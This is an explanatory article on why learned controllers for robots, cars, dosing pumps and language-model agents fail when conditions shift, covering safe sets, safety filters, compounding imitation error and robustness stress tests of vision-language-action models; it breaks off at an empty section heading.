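# Learned controllers under changed conditions: why they fail and how to bound them with readable safety envelopes and guardrails

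## Learned controllers, changing conditions and safety envelopes

A learned controller is software that chooses actions for a physical or digital system using a rule learned from data rather than one written by an engineer. Examples include a neural network that makes a four-legged robot walk, a program that sets the dose of an insulin pump, and a language-model agent that buys goods and edits files for its user. Each learns under some range of conditions and is then used in conditions that may fall outside that range. Engineers can train the controller to cope with more conditions, and they can impose limits that apply whatever it proposes. Both approaches use a small set of terms, mostly from control theory, the branch of engineering that studies how to steer a system by measuring and correcting it.

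### State, action, dynamics, controller

The state is everything about a system and its surroundings that bears on what happens next. For a car that means position, speed and heading, and the whereabouts of anything it could hit. An action is whatever the controller can set, such as the steering angle or the brake pressure. The dynamics are the rule by which the state changes in response to an action. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, a tutorial on the field, write the rule like this:

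xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, uₖ, wₖ)

Here xₖ and uₖ are the state and action at step k, and wₖ is a disturbance, such as a gust of wind. The function f is the dynamics, which gives the next state. For the same speed and brake pressure, f gives a higher next speed on ice than on dry asphalt.

A controller seldom has direct access to the state. It works from observations, such as camera images, wheel speeds or a glucose reading, which may be noisy, late or incomplete. The controller is the mapping from observations to actions. It runs in a loop, where each action changes the state and the new state produces the observation that leads to the next action. Papers on reinforcement learning call this mapping a policy. "Policy" can also mean an organisation's written rules, so "controller" is the safer name for the mapping, and "written policy" for rules in words or code about what a language model may say or do.

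### How a controller learns

In reinforcement learning, the designer defines a reward, a number that scores each step, and the controller learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can over time. Schoellig and colleagues illustrate this with a cart that carries a hinged pole. The reward is high when the pole is upright, the cart is near the middle of its track and the pole is not swinging fast. The controller isn't told how to achieve this. During training it takes some actions at random, because it has no other way to discover whether an untried action is better. This is harmless on a toy cart but would be unacceptable on a patient's insulin pump. These methods also usually need a lot of data, and they don't guarantee safety by themselves.

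Imitation learning involves no trial and error. An expert performs the task, a recorder stores each situation and the action the expert takes, and a neural network learns to predict the action from the situation. The expert can be a person, or it can be a program that needs heavy computation to choose each action, in which case the network serves as a faster copy. Either way, the data cover only situations the expert encountered.

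Training on real hardware is slow and breaks things, so robotics groups commonly train a controller in a simulator and then move it to the machine. A simulator only approximates f and the sensors. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025) state in *The Reality Gap in Robotics* that there are no perfect simulators. Friction and mass are hard to measure and may change over time, and joints wear. A battery's voltage drops under load, which weakens the motor, yet simulators rarely include the battery. A controller can even score well in simulation by exploiting an error in the simulator, which is no use on the real machine. Moving a controller from simulator to machine is therefore itself a change of conditions, even when nothing else has changed.

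### Three kinds of shift

Distribution shift is any difference between the conditions a controller was trained on and those it operates in. The term covers three kinds of change with different causes.

The first is a change in the dynamics, written f in the notation above. For example, a controller that learned to brake on dry roads is now on a wet one. It may receive much the same camera image and apply much the same brake pressure, but the car travels further before it stops.

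Observations can also change while the dynamics stay the same. If mud covers part of the camera lens, the tyres, brakes and road behave as they did in training, but the link between the state and the signal that reaches the controller has changed, so a pedestrian can be on the road and missing from the image. *Physical AI* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) lists typical symptoms of both problems. Wrong dynamics show up as overshoot, sluggish response or unexpected slipping, and wrong observations as a correct plan that the robot carries out in the wrong place or at the wrong time.

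The controller itself causes the remaining kind of change, even if nothing else in the world changes. Imagine a network that learned to steer from recordings of a careful driver who always kept to the middle of the lane. It makes a small error and drifts towards the verge. Because the driver never went there, the recordings don't show how to get back, so the network's next action is likely to be worse than its last. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) studied this problem in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, using steering in a racing game among other tasks. They traced it to an assumption behind most statistical learning, that each example is independent of the others and comes from the same source. The assumption is reasonable for a program that labels photographs, where a mistake on one doesn't affect the next, but false for a controller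 that steers, because each action affects what it sees next.

More or better demonstrations can reduce the shift caused by a learned controller's own errors, but they do not remove the other kinds. In *Distributionally Robust Imitation Learning*, Gahlawat, Aboudonia and colleagues (2025) distinguish this shift from the shift caused by disturbances and an inaccurate model of the system, which they note would remain even if the controller copied its expert perfectly. For example, a controller that perfectly copies someone driving on dry roads has still learned only how to drive on dry roads.

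In practice, these kinds of change occur together. Rain makes the road slippery and leaves drops on the lens, and a car that slides may end up at an angle to the lane that its training data never contained. The distinctions are still useful because the remedies differ; cleaning the lens does not help the car brake on a wet road. *Physical AI* classifies the problems slightly differently. It has a separate entry for objects, tasks and starting positions that training left out, which also put a controller in unfamiliar states, but through outside circumstances rather than its own steering. Another entry covers simulators that count an attempt as a success when it would fail in reality. This is a scoring error and can occur even when conditions have not changed.

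### Envelopes, safe sets and filters

A safety envelope is the set of stated limits a system must stay within, whatever its controller proposes. An established example is flight envelope protection, which keeps an aircraft within the range of conditions it can fly in. A limit can apply to the system's state (a car stays at least a metre from any wall) or to its actions (a pump gives no more than a set amount of insulin in an hour).

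The constraint set contains the states that break no limit at this moment. It is easy to check, but being in it doesn't guarantee that the system can stay within its limits. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving towards it at 100 miles an hour. If the only limit is that the car must not hit the wall, the car is still in the constraint set, even though nothing can now prevent a crash. The safe set contains only the states from which some available sequence of actions keeps the system within every limit from now on, so it includes the car only if the car can still stop in time.

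By this definition, the safe set depends on the dynamics and on what the brakes and steering can do. When the road turns wet, the limit and the constraint set stay the same, but the safe set shrinks because a distance that was ample for stopping may no longer be enough. A safe set computed for a dry road is then wrong. Hobbs and colleagues point out that, in general, a guarantee derived from a model is invalid once the real system departs significantly from that model. The usual protection is a margin, a distance kept from the limit to allow for errors in the model of the dynamics. A larger margin tolerates larger errors but restricts the system more.

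A safety filter checks each action the controller proposes before the machine carries it out. The filter passes on any action that would keep the system in the safe set and replaces any other, either with a similar action that is safe or with the output of a fallback controller, which is simpler and trusted. A car's fallback controller might only brake hard in its lane. Reinforcement learning researchers call such a filter a shield, and aerospace engineers use the term run-time assurance. Computing the largest possible safe set is often too hard, so engineers may use a smaller one, made up of the states from which a particular fallback controller can keep the system within every limit.

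The filter works regardless of how the controller produces its proposals. The controller could be a neural network with billions of parameters or a human, as in 2016, when an automatic system pulled an F-16 out of a dive after the student pilot had lost consciousness. Hobbs and colleagues stress that engineers can therefore replace or retrain the controller without verifying the filter again. But the filter still depends on its own model of the dynamics, which can be wrong on the wet road, and if it uses the same camera as the controller, the mud on the lens obscures the view for both.

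An envelope is interpretable if a person responsible for the system can read each limit, relate it to a hazard, and check whether the system kept it. This is a more modest demand than the usual one in machine learning, where interpretability usually means understanding what happens inside a network. Hobbs and colleagues' requirement that two aircraft in formation never come within 30 metres of each other meets this standard. Anyone can read the limit, the hazard is a collision, and people can check afterwards from recorded positions whether the aircraft complied. A rule that a second neural network's "risk score" must stay below 0.3 does not meet the standard. It is just as short, and people can check from a log whether the score stayed low, but nobody can say which hazard a score of 0.31 stands for without first trusting the second network.

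A limit can be easy to read even when the safe set used to enforce it is not. The safe set for those two aircraft is a region in a space of eight numbers, the positions and velocities of both, and no one can grasp its boundary at a glance. The responsible person can be accountable for the 30-metre limit but depends on the engineers' evidence that the filter maintains it.

### The same picture for a language-model agent

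A language-model agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, using software tools to look up information and make changes. Researchers now routinely describe such agents in the terms set out above. In *ProgAgent* (2026), the environment's part of the state consists of databases, workspace files and the tools. The agent's actions are tool calls and written replies, and it receives only observations, never the full state. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) treats the controller as the language model together with the surrounding software that writes the prompts, manages memory and routes the tool calls, while the tools belong to the environment. Under this division, a new prompt template changes the controller, and an update to the payment service changes the dynamics.

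| | Self-driving car | Shopping agent |
|---|---|---|
| State | Position, speed, nearby objects | Cart, bank balance, orders, files |
| Observation | Camera images, wheel speeds | Text of web pages and tool results |
| Action | Steering angle, brake pressure | A tool call or a message |
| Dynamics | Mechanics of tyres, brakes and road | Code behind the tools, reactions of people |
| Controller | Neural network | Language model and surrounding software |
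| A limit | Stay a metre from any wall | Keep the cart total within the budget |
| A fallback | Brake in lane | Take items out of the cart |

Tool-using agents face the same kinds of shift. *AgentRobustBench* (2026), a benchmark that borrows the simulator-to-reality idea from robotics, alters the dynamics by making a tool time out or return an authentication error after the agent's first call, and alters the observations by adding noisy text. An agent can also cause a shift itself, for example by writing a wrong figure into a spreadsheet at the start of a job and reading it back an hour later as a fact.

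The distinction between constraint set and safe set also applies to language-model agents. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025), which carries the whole control-theoretic scheme over to these agents, uses a shopping task in which the agent can remove only a few items before checkout. If the cart is so full that even the best choice of removals leaves it over budget, then, like the car two feet from the wall, the agent can no longer avoid failure, even though it hasn't spent any money yet.

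The fit is imperfect in several places, and the most serious problem is the dynamics. For a car, mechanics gives engineers an f that has the right form, even though its details are wrong. There is no agreed equation for what happens after an agent sends an e-mail. Some parts of the agent's environment are easier to model. *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025), which analyses a benchmark of customer-service tasks, models the database tools as deterministic, so the same call in the same state always has the same effect. The customer's replies are random draws from a simulated user. Real customers and other companies' websites are harder to predict. Pandya and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs simulators with reliable signals about whether harm occurred, and that such simulators are still an open problem for many kinds of agent. Without a usable f, engineers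 have to estimate the safe set because they cannot derive it.

Some limits also depend on meaning. A person can read "Do not disclose confidential information" and relate it to a hazard, but whether a given paragraph broke it is a judgement about what the paragraph says and who will read it, and two careful reviewers may disagree. "Keep the bank balance above the monthly cost of living" can be checked by comparing two numbers, and Pandya and colleagues deliberately define failure by outcomes of this sort rather than by the agent's wording. Limits that depend on meaning make the third part of the test for an interpretable limit, checking whether the system kept it, much harder to meet for an agent than for an aircraft.

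Because of these differences, the safety components around language models have their own names. A guardrail is a component outside the model that checks its inputs, outputs or actions against a written policy or a predicted harm. A gate is a guardrail that allows, blocks or replaces an agent's action before it takes effect, which makes it the type most similar to a safety filter. Many guardrails lack a safety filter's fallback controller. They refuse and do nothing else, which is not always safe. Pandya and colleagues give the example of an agent driving a car towards an obstacle at speed, which crashes if the agent declines to steer.

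## Why a controller fails when the dynamics change

The main mechanism already appears in a system whose state is one number. Let x be an error that the controller should remove, such as a car's distance in metres from the middle of its lane, and let the dynamics be

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + b·uₜ

The constant b sets how strongly the action u moves the state. The controller is u = −k·x, which pushes back in proportion to the error, and training consists of finding a good value for the gain k. Putting the controller into the dynamics gives

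xₜ₊₁ = (1 − b·k)·xₜ

so every step multiplies the error by 1 − bk. The error dies away if this factor lies between −1 and 1, which requires bk to lie between 0 and 2. Engineers call such a loop stable.

Suppose b is 1 throughout training. A gain of k = 1 then makes the factor zero and removes the whole error in one step. No other gain is faster, so an effective training method that rewards small errors will settle on it. With k = 1, the loop is stable only for b below 2. If the car now travels faster, the same steering moves it further sideways in each step, and b might rise to 2.2. The factor becomes −1.2, and errors grow by 20% a step. An error of 10 cm becomes 12 cm on the other side of the lane, then 14.4 cm on the first side, and reaches 62 cm after ten steps. The controller is still applying the rule it learned, but that rule is wrong for the new dynamics.

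A gain of 0.5 is slower at b = 1, where it only halves the error at each step, but it stays stable up to b = 4.

| Gain k | Factor at b = 1 | Factor at b = 2.2 | Stable for b below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −1.2 | 2 |
| 0.62 | 0.38 | −0.36 | 3.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 4 |

The stability margin is the gap between the b used in training and the b at which the loop becomes unstable. Moving from k = 0.5 to k = 1 cuts the sum of squared errors at b = 1 by a quarter, but it also halves the b at which the loop becomes unstable. The reward at b = 1 doesn't account for behaviour at b = 2, so optimising for b = 1 alone reduces the margin. The middle row shows the best gain if the reward penalises squared actions as heavily as squared errors. This gain has more margin than k = 1, but only as a side effect of a penalty that the designer may have added to save fuel.

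### Optimal controllers with no guaranteed margin

Control engineers faced this problem long before neural networks were used for control. When the dynamics are linear and the cost is quadratic, they can calculate the optimal controller exactly. If that controller observes the full state, it is called a linear-quadratic regulator (LQR) and has wide stability margins. Postlethwaite (2000) explained in an e-mail that, in continuous time, the loop stays stable even if the effect of the controller's actions grows by any factor or falls by half. A controller that acts at intervals only approaches these margins as the intervals shrink, which is why the fully observed loop above has a finite limit.

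When the measurements are noisy and partial, the optimal solution adds a Kalman filter, which estimates the state by predicting the effect of each action and correcting the prediction with the next measurement. The combination is called LQG, for linear-quadratic-Gaussian. Doyle (1978) showed in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* that it has no guaranteed stability margins.

The proof is a counterexample with two state variables and one measurement. A factor m, equal to 1 in the design, multiplies the effect of the action. The loop can be stable only if

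m < 1 + 1/(d·f), where f = 2 + √(4 + q) and d = 2 + √(4 + σ)

Here q is the weight on errors in the cost, and σ is the strength of the disturbances. A designer who weights errors heavily and expects large disturbances makes d and f large, so the tolerable increase in m approaches zero. With q and σ both at 1,000, an increase of 0.09% is too much. The failure comes from the filter, which predicts with m = 1 whatever the real value is, so the gain acts on a wrong estimate of the state.

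Reinforcement learning doesn't avoid this, because it can be used to solve the LQG problem. In *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Venkataraman and Seiler (2018) tested a learner on a version of the counterexample. The learner adjusted four controller parameters to raise the reward, starting from 30,000 random points, and its controller didn't use the equations of the dynamics. The best result had an LQG cost 8.3% above the exact optimum. It was stable only while the strength of its actions stayed between 0.9633 and 1.0109 times the training value, so an actuator 1.1% stronger would make the loop unstable. The exact optimum was even more fragile, with a range of 0.9802 to 1.0007. They computed the expected reward exactly instead of estimating it from trials, so noisy training data cannot have caused the fragility.

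In this example, training with larger random disturbances reduces the controller's margin further. A gust pushes the system from outside regardless of what the controller does, whereas an error in m multiplies every action and feeds back through the control loop. Training against gusts therefore can't replace training against changed dynamics.

The counterexample is deliberately hard, with dynamics that are unstable without control, but Venkataraman and Seiler also found fragile controllers in a simplified model of a flexible aircraft. They repeated the training 25 times and got controllers with similar costs that differed greatly in how much change they could tolerate. The controllers' disk margins, which measure tolerance to combined changes in the strength and timing of the response, ranged from 1.0131 to 1.31, where 1 means no tolerance.

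Longer training does not solve the problem either. *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification* (2019) tested controllers for simulated robots and found that training the ordinary controller on significantly more samples did not improve its performance under changed dynamics and sometimes made it worse. The paper attributes this to overfitting to the nominal conditions.

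### From error in the dynamics to lost return

With a single state variable, the equation directly shows the effect of a wrong b. For larger systems, the simulation lemma from reinforcement learning bounds how much a controller's expected return can differ between two worlds whose dynamics differ by a stated amount. Kearns and Singh proved the original in 2002 for an algorithm that builds a model while it explores. Their version limits the error in each transition probability and leaves the constants unspecified. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) gives the later form with exact constants.

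Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and a discount factor γ reduces the weight of a reward t steps ahead to γᵗ. Let η be the largest difference in expected reward between the two worlds. Let ε be the largest difference between their probability distributions over the next state, measured by adding up the absolute differences, so that it runs from 0 to 2. If V and V̂ are the expected returns of the same controller in the two worlds, then

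|V − V̂| ≤ η/(1 − γ) + γ·ε/(2·(1 − γ)²)

The effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is roughly the number of future steps that matter. The effect of reward errors grows in proportion to this horizon, while the effect of errors in the dynamics grows with its square, because a wrong transition changes every reward that follows.

The formula overstates large errors, since it treats probability that has already gone astray as if it could go astray again. Lobel and Parr correct this and obtain

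|V − V̂| ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − (1 − η)/(1 − γ·(1 − ε/2))

which no one can improve, because they exhibit two worlds that differ by exactly this much. In one of them the system stays for ever in a state that pays 1 per step. In the other it has a chance of ε/2 at each step of slipping into a state that pays nothing and has no exit. This is a fair picture of a walking robot that falls slightly more often than its simulator predicts and can't get up.

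With γ = 0.99, the largest possible return is 100. If the rewards agree and 0.1% of the probability goes to the wrong next state at each step, the older formula bounds the loss at 9.9 and the exact one at 9.0. At 1%, the bounds are 99 and 49.7, so the controller can lose about half of the largest possible return.

These figures are for one fixed controller. When training selects the controller that performs best under the wrong dynamics, it can fall short of the best controller for the real dynamics by twice as much. This is because training can both underrate the best controller and overrate the one it selects, and the two errors add up.

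The lemma is more useful for explaining the mechanism than for predicting the size of the loss. Its ε is the worst case over every state, including states the controller never visits. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a second version that uses the average error over the training data, but has to add a term for how far the controller's behaviour departs from the behaviour that produced the data. A more basic difficulty for machines is that ε doesn't measure how far apart the next states are under the old and new dynamics. If b changes from 1 to 1.01 in the one-gain example, the next state is a single point in both cases, but a different point. The two distributions don't overlap, so ε takes its maximum value of 2 and the bound permits the loss of every reward after the first step, even though the change would barely affect the loop with k = 1. A useful bound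 for such a system has to account for the distance between the two states and whether the loop then shrinks or stretches it, which is again a question of stability.

### Small errors that compound

Imitation adds another error, because the learned controller never matches its expert exactly. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) bounds the resulting loss by a term that grows with the square of the task's length. Suppose the imitator departs from the expert's action with probability p at each step, as measured on the expert's own states, and a bad step adds at most 1 to the loss. The first mistake may come at any of T steps. After it, the imitator may be in a state the expert never visited, and in the worst case every remaining step is bad. The extra loss is therefore at most about p·T², compared with p·T if mistakes didn't affect later steps. With one mistake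 in a thousand steps, a 100-step task can have an extra loss of 10 instead of 0.1. At 1,000 steps, the bound allows the whole task to fail.

The quadratic growth may be too pessimistic for discrete choices, such as chess moves or words in a sentence. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra found that with a suitable training loss, performance may not worsen as the task gets longer. But both results count a mistake whenever the imitator's action differs from the expert's. A steering angle can be close to the expert's but is almost never equal to it, so p is 1 and the bound gives no useful limit.

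In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove that an imitator's error can grow faster than quadratically with the number of steps, even under very favourable conditions. They assume that the expert is smooth and deterministic, and that the effect of any disturbance shrinks geometrically, both under the expert's control and with no control at all. The imitator's action must be a smooth function of the current state, plus at most some random noise that is the same everywhere. On some tasks, such an imitator can come close to the expert on the states the expert visits, yet its error in use is larger by at least a constant times 1.05ᴴ, where H is the number of steps. The value of 1.05ᴴ is about 130 after 100 steps and 17,000 after 200, although the error stops growing at a ceiling that depends on how smooth the imitator is.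 The result covers every method that learns from the recordings alone, including those that know the reward.

The proof uses two systems that can't be told apart using the recordings. The state has two directions, called forwards and sideways here. In the relevant recordings, the state has no sideways error, and the two systems and their experts behave identically. The systems differ in how a sideways error changes over time. With convenient constants, an imitator that copies the experts' forward behaviour multiplies a sideways error at each step by 1.4 + a in system A and by −0.9 + a in system B, where a is the imitator's own sideways response. System A is stable only if a is between −2.4 and −0.4, and system B only if a is between −0.1 and 1.9, so no value of a stabilises both. The best compromise, a = −0.25, lets the error grow by 15% a step in either system.

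Doing nothing would be safe in both systems. In system A, a coupling between the two directions damps the sideways error, but copying the expert's forward action cancels that coupling. The proof then requires only a small initial sideways error, which arises in another region of the state space, where the expert's action is a complicated function that the imitator can only approximate.

The theorem applies to a learner that doesn't know the system's dynamics. Someone who knew them could rule out controllers that fail to stabilise the system. But A and B can also stand for one machine before and after a change. An imitator that happens to suit A will fail once the machine behaves like B, and the recordings contained no evidence that it would.

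Simchowitz and colleagues also trained neural networks on a system of this kind. As training went on, the error on held-out recordings fell while the error in use rose, so the held-out error was a misleading measure of whether a controller was ready. Random actions did better than any of the learned controllers because the system damped their effects.

The result does not hold in several cases. If the recorded states cover the neighbourhood of the expert's path, plain imitation works, and the bound on the error in use grows only linearly with the number of steps. Adding random noise to the expert's actions during recording can provide this coverage, because the expert then has to demonstrate corrections.

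Action chunking can also prevent errors from growing exponentially. The controller chooses a short sequence of actions and carries it out without checking the state. Feedback can't amplify an error within a chunk, so the error shrinks if the system is stable without feedback. In the experiments, which used chunks of four or eight actions, the exponential growth disappeared. However, the controller can't react to a change in the dynamics until the chunk ends.

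Diffusion policies, which produce an action by gradually refining random noise, also did better than plain imitation. They can produce quite different actions in the same state, and a toy case shows why that could help. Suppose an error grows by half at each step, and it is unknown whether it also changes sign. Any fixed linear response fails for one of the two signs. A controller that picks between the two possible corrections with equal probability removes the error half the time and triples it otherwise. After five steps, the error remains in only one run in 32, but in that run it is 243 times its original size. The average of a capped cost may look acceptable, but that run would break a hard limit on the state. Simchowitz and colleagues describe their evidence for the benefit of such controllers as preliminary.

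None of these changes to the controller helps in general when the dynamics are unstable without control. For that case they prove that, on some tasks with enough state variables, growth is at least 2ᴴ, up to a fixed ceiling, for any controller learned from recordings alone, however elaborate. The remaining options are better coverage in the recordings, or further contact with the expert or the system. Gahlawat and colleagues caution that an expert on call or repeated trials are often prohibitively expensive for safety-critical systems.

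### Flaws in the simulator that training rewards

In the one-gain example, the model was right and the world changed, but a controller that exploits an error in its simulator can fail even on a machine that never changed. Training searches for high return and cannot distinguish return that comes from good control from return that comes from a simulator error. Suppose 1,000 candidate controllers all have a true return of 50, and the simulator's estimate for each is off by a random amount, typically 5. The highest estimate will be about 66, even though the controller that receives it is no better than the others. This kind of overestimate doubled the bound in the simulation lemma, and it grows as the search becomes more thorough.

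So the simulator with the smallest average error may not be the best one to train in. Gu, Chitta and colleagues (2026) offer evidence on this from driving in *Dynamics Distillation for Efficient and Transferable Control Learning*. They recorded eight hours of driving in BeamNG, a detailed but slow car simulator, and fitted three fast models of the car's dynamics to the recordings. The models were a simple bicycle model that cannot slip, a physics-based model with a neural network estimating its parameters, and a transformer that learned everything from data. They trained controllers inside each model, then ran them on a racetrack in BeamNG.

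| Model used for training | Position error after 1 second of prediction | Average steering change per step, back in BeamNG |
|---|---|---|
| Bicycle | 54 cm | 0.018 |
| Physics-based | 33 cm | 0.007 |
| Transformer | 21 cm | 0.034 |

The transformer predicted best, yet the controller trained in it steered the most jerkily, with more than four times the steering change of the physics-based one. Even the crude bicycle model produced a smoother controller. Gu and colleagues suggest, as "one possible explanation", that the controller learned to exploit subtle errors in the transformer, but they did not test this directly. The harm was modest, since all three controllers finished the lap on dry asphalt, about 9 cm from the intended line on average. The study shows that predictive accuracy is not a sufficient guide for choosing a training simulator.

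A result on ice fits the same suspicion. The group trained controllers on mixed asphalt and ice, and gave some of them a label for the current surface. With the physics-based model, extended by a learned correction for the surface, controllers with the label covered 29% of an icy lap before losing control, and those without it covered 83%. Their explanation is that the label ties a controller to the model's version of ice, which is wrong in detail, while a controller without the label has to respond to the car's actual sideways speed and rotation. With the transformer, the figures were 54% and 59%, a difference well within the variation between runs, so the effect depends on the model.

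Driving well on asphalt did not prevent failure on ice. The controller with the smoothest steering on the dry track, trained only on asphalt, covered about 30% of the lap once ice patches were added.

### Limits that hold only on average

The remaining cause is that designers often put a safety limit into training as a cap on an average, for example by allowing no more than 5% of training runs to leave a permitted range. Gahlawat, Karumanchi and Hovakimyan (2025), in *L1-DRAC*, point out that statistical learning gives low error on average over the training distribution. They consider errors in the model of the dynamics perhaps the most significant source of distribution shift.

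The one-gain loop shows that a controller can pass on average while failing every patient in a small group. Now x is a patient's deviation from a target, u is the adjustment to a dose, and b is the patient's sensitivity to the drug. (Real patients respond more slowly and less simply.) The training set has 96 simulated patients with b = 1 and four with b = 2.2. Each starts with a deviation of 1, and the deviation should never exceed 2. With k = 1, the 96 reach their target in one step. For the other four, the deviation grows by 20% a step and exceeds 2 at the fourth step. The controller still passes because only 4% of runs break the limit, and the cap is 5%.

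For those four patients, though, the controller breaks the limit in every run. The pass rate depends as much on the mix of patients as on the controller, so it can change even when the controller and every individual patient stay the same. In a clinic where 40% of patients are that sensitive, the same controller breaks the limit in 40% of runs. The average didn't include any patient with b = 2.5, and such a patient exceeds the limit at the second step.

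## Measuring the loss before deployment

A clinic can simulate a patient with b = 2.5 to see how a dosing controller would treat one before such a patient arrives. In such a stress test, engineers change one thing about the system, run the controller, and compare the result with a run in which nothing changed. Unlike a training average, the test gives a separate figure for each condition.

### Designing the test

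The test starts from a list of everything that may change in use. *LIBERO-RIG* (2026), a benchmark for robot arms, lists hardware changes: bumped or remounted cameras, drift in the calibration between camera and arm, different control rates, worn gripper pads, and mounting the arm on a different table. *RADAR* (2026), which tests on real robots, adds changes in the arm's inertia, surface friction, cable drag, and the delay when the controller runs on a remote computer.

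Each item needs a range in physical units that lies partly inside the training conditions and partly outside them. The upper end matters most. In the one-gain loop with k = 1, errors still halve at every step when b = 1.5, so a test that stops there gives no sign that the loop becomes unstable at b = 2. Testers should therefore increase the strength of each change until the controller fails or the change exceeds anything the system could plausibly encounter.

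Sometimes the conditions come as recordings and cannot be adjusted. Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026), in *CONTROLLEDSHIFTS*, handle this case for programs that predict where road users will go. They score every recorded scene on one property, such as its relevance to safety, then train without the highest-scoring 15% and test on those scenes.

Changing one factor at a time shows what caused any loss, and testing each factor at several strengths shows how the loss varies with the size of the change. Each changed run also needs an unchanged partner with the same task, starting position and random seed, so that differences in difficulty between tasks cancel out. *Spatially Grounded Latent Lookahead for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) uses the same kind of pairing to compare two robot controllers on the same 10,030 test episodes. The success rate rose from 84.45% to 86.21%, with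 a 95% interval for the gain of 1.1 to 2.4 percentage points. Two separate samples of that size would have given an interval about 50% wider.

Pairing also reveals changes that cancel in the average. In *RoboDyna* (2026), a benchmark that compares robot controllers with and without the effects of computing delay, average success changed modestly, but a small percentage of episodes flipped between success and failure.

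If S₀ is the success rate in the unchanged runs and S₁ the rate in the changed ones, the report for each factor and strength should give S₁ itself and two comparisons:

drop = S₀ − S₁

retention = S₁ / S₀

Both the points lost and the share of performance retained can make a weak controller look good. A controller whose success rate falls from 90% to 60% loses 30 points and retains 67% of its original rate. One that falls from 30% to 20% loses only 10 points and also retains 67%, but it now fails four times in five. Navarro and colleagues report a real example. On held-out traffic scenes, the error of a crude predictor, which had no information about the map or other road users, rose by 12%, from 11.4 to 12.8 metres. The error of AutoBot, a more sophisticated predictor, rose by 27%, but only from 2.6 to 3.3 metres.

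Success rates also don't measure safety. An arm that stops short of a cup and an arm that knocks it off the table both count as failures, so the test should record how close each run came to every safety limit.

### Seven robot controllers under 22 changes

*LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied most of this procedure to seven publicly available vision-language-action models. These controllers turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The tasks came from LIBERO, a standard simulated benchmark in which a robot arm does things like opening a drawer or putting a bowl on a plate.

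The group defined 22 perturbations, which are deliberate changes to the camera images, the instruction, the robot's readings of its own position, its actions, or the scene. With 40 tasks, three strengths and five random seeds, that makes 13,200 perturbed runs per model. Another 200 unchanged runs per model bring the total for all seven models to 93,800. With 200 runs per setting, one different outcome changes the success rate by half a percentage point. That is precise enough to compare models, but a safety claim needs many more trials.

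The models succeeded in 79 to 97% of the unchanged runs and 40 to 63% of the changed ones, so they retained 50 to 65% of their original success rates. The table shows three of the perturbations, with detailed results for Physical Intelligence's π0.5, the model with the highest success rate in the unchanged runs.

| Change | Three strengths | Success of π0.5 at each | Average retention, seven models |
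|---|---|---|---|
| Actions arrive late | 1, 3, 5 steps | 72.5%, 63.5%, 35.0% | 48% |
| Friction and mass of objects | Factors of 0.8–1.25, 0.67–1.5, 0.5–2 | 66.5%, 70.5%, 71.0% | 70% |
| Something covers part of the image | 10%, 20%, 40% of it | 62.0%, 45.0%, 21.5% | 33% |

The ranking in the last column, where a blocked view is worse than a delay and a delay is worse than a change in the objects, depends on the strengths tested. There is no basis for equating 40% of an image being covered with a delay of five steps. *RobustVLA* (2025), which used its own set of 17 perturbations, found actions to be the most fragile part of the loop, but in LIBERO-MOR, models retained more under changes to actions (61%) than under changes to images (55%) or instructions (56%). Each curve is more useful when read at the size of change expected on site. If the link to a robot never adds more than one step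 of delay, the relevant figure for π0.5 is 72.5%.

All seven models lost more as the delay grew, and with a delay of five steps they retained only 16 to 45%. The losses showed no such trend as the friction and mass ranges widened, and π0.5 did slightly better with the widest range than with the narrowest. One reason is that the software draws values at random from each range, so about a third of the friction values drawn from the widest range lie inside the narrowest.

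That doesn't explain why π0.5 loses 30 points even at the narrowest range. Other very mild changes, such as light image compression and faint camera noise, each lower its score by about 23 points. Either these models are sensitive to trivial changes, or the changed runs differ from the unchanged ones in some way besides the perturbation. A comparison in *E0.5* (Lai, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) points to the second explanation. It reports that π0.5 scores 96% under changed lighting on LIBERO-Plus, an older benchmark with the same underlying tasks. Under changed brightness in LIBERO-MOR, π0.5 scores about 75% at every strength.

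The time limit may account for some of the loss, because every attempt ends after 220 steps and a disturbance that merely slows the arm can count as a failure. Running the perturbation software at zero strength would show how much of the loss comes from the test itself, but LIBERO-MOR has no such setting. The trend across strengths is therefore better evidence of a disturbance's effect than the gap from the unchanged runs, and the 70% retention is weak evidence of how friction in particular affects the controller.

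Two models that score the same under unchanged conditions can fail in different places. NVIDIA's GR00T-N1.7 and AVA-VLA both succeeded in 95% of unchanged runs, but under changed conditions GR00T-N1.7 succeeded in 57.4% and AVA-VLA in 49.7%. They differed most when distracting clauses were added to the instruction. With one such clause, GR00T-N1.7 succeeded in 63% of runs and AVA-VLA in 1.5%. On the other three changes to the instruction (rewording, vagueness and typing errors), AVA-VLA did better, succeeding in about 58% of runs against 52%. AVA-VLA is therefore a poor choice for a site where people chat to the robot while giving it orders, but this weakness doesn't matter if the instructions are fixed.

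A complete failure under one perturbation may barely change the overall average. With 22 equally weighted perturbations, it lowers a 95% score by only 4.3 points. The figure to examine before release is the worst result among the changes that can occur at the site.

Ranking the models by their drop in success rate alone would also have been misleading. UniVLA lost 39 points and AVA-VLA lost 45, but UniVLA started lower, at 79%, and succeeded in only 40% of runs under perturbation, 10 points fewer than AVA-VLA.

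### A year of scores on LIBERO-Plus

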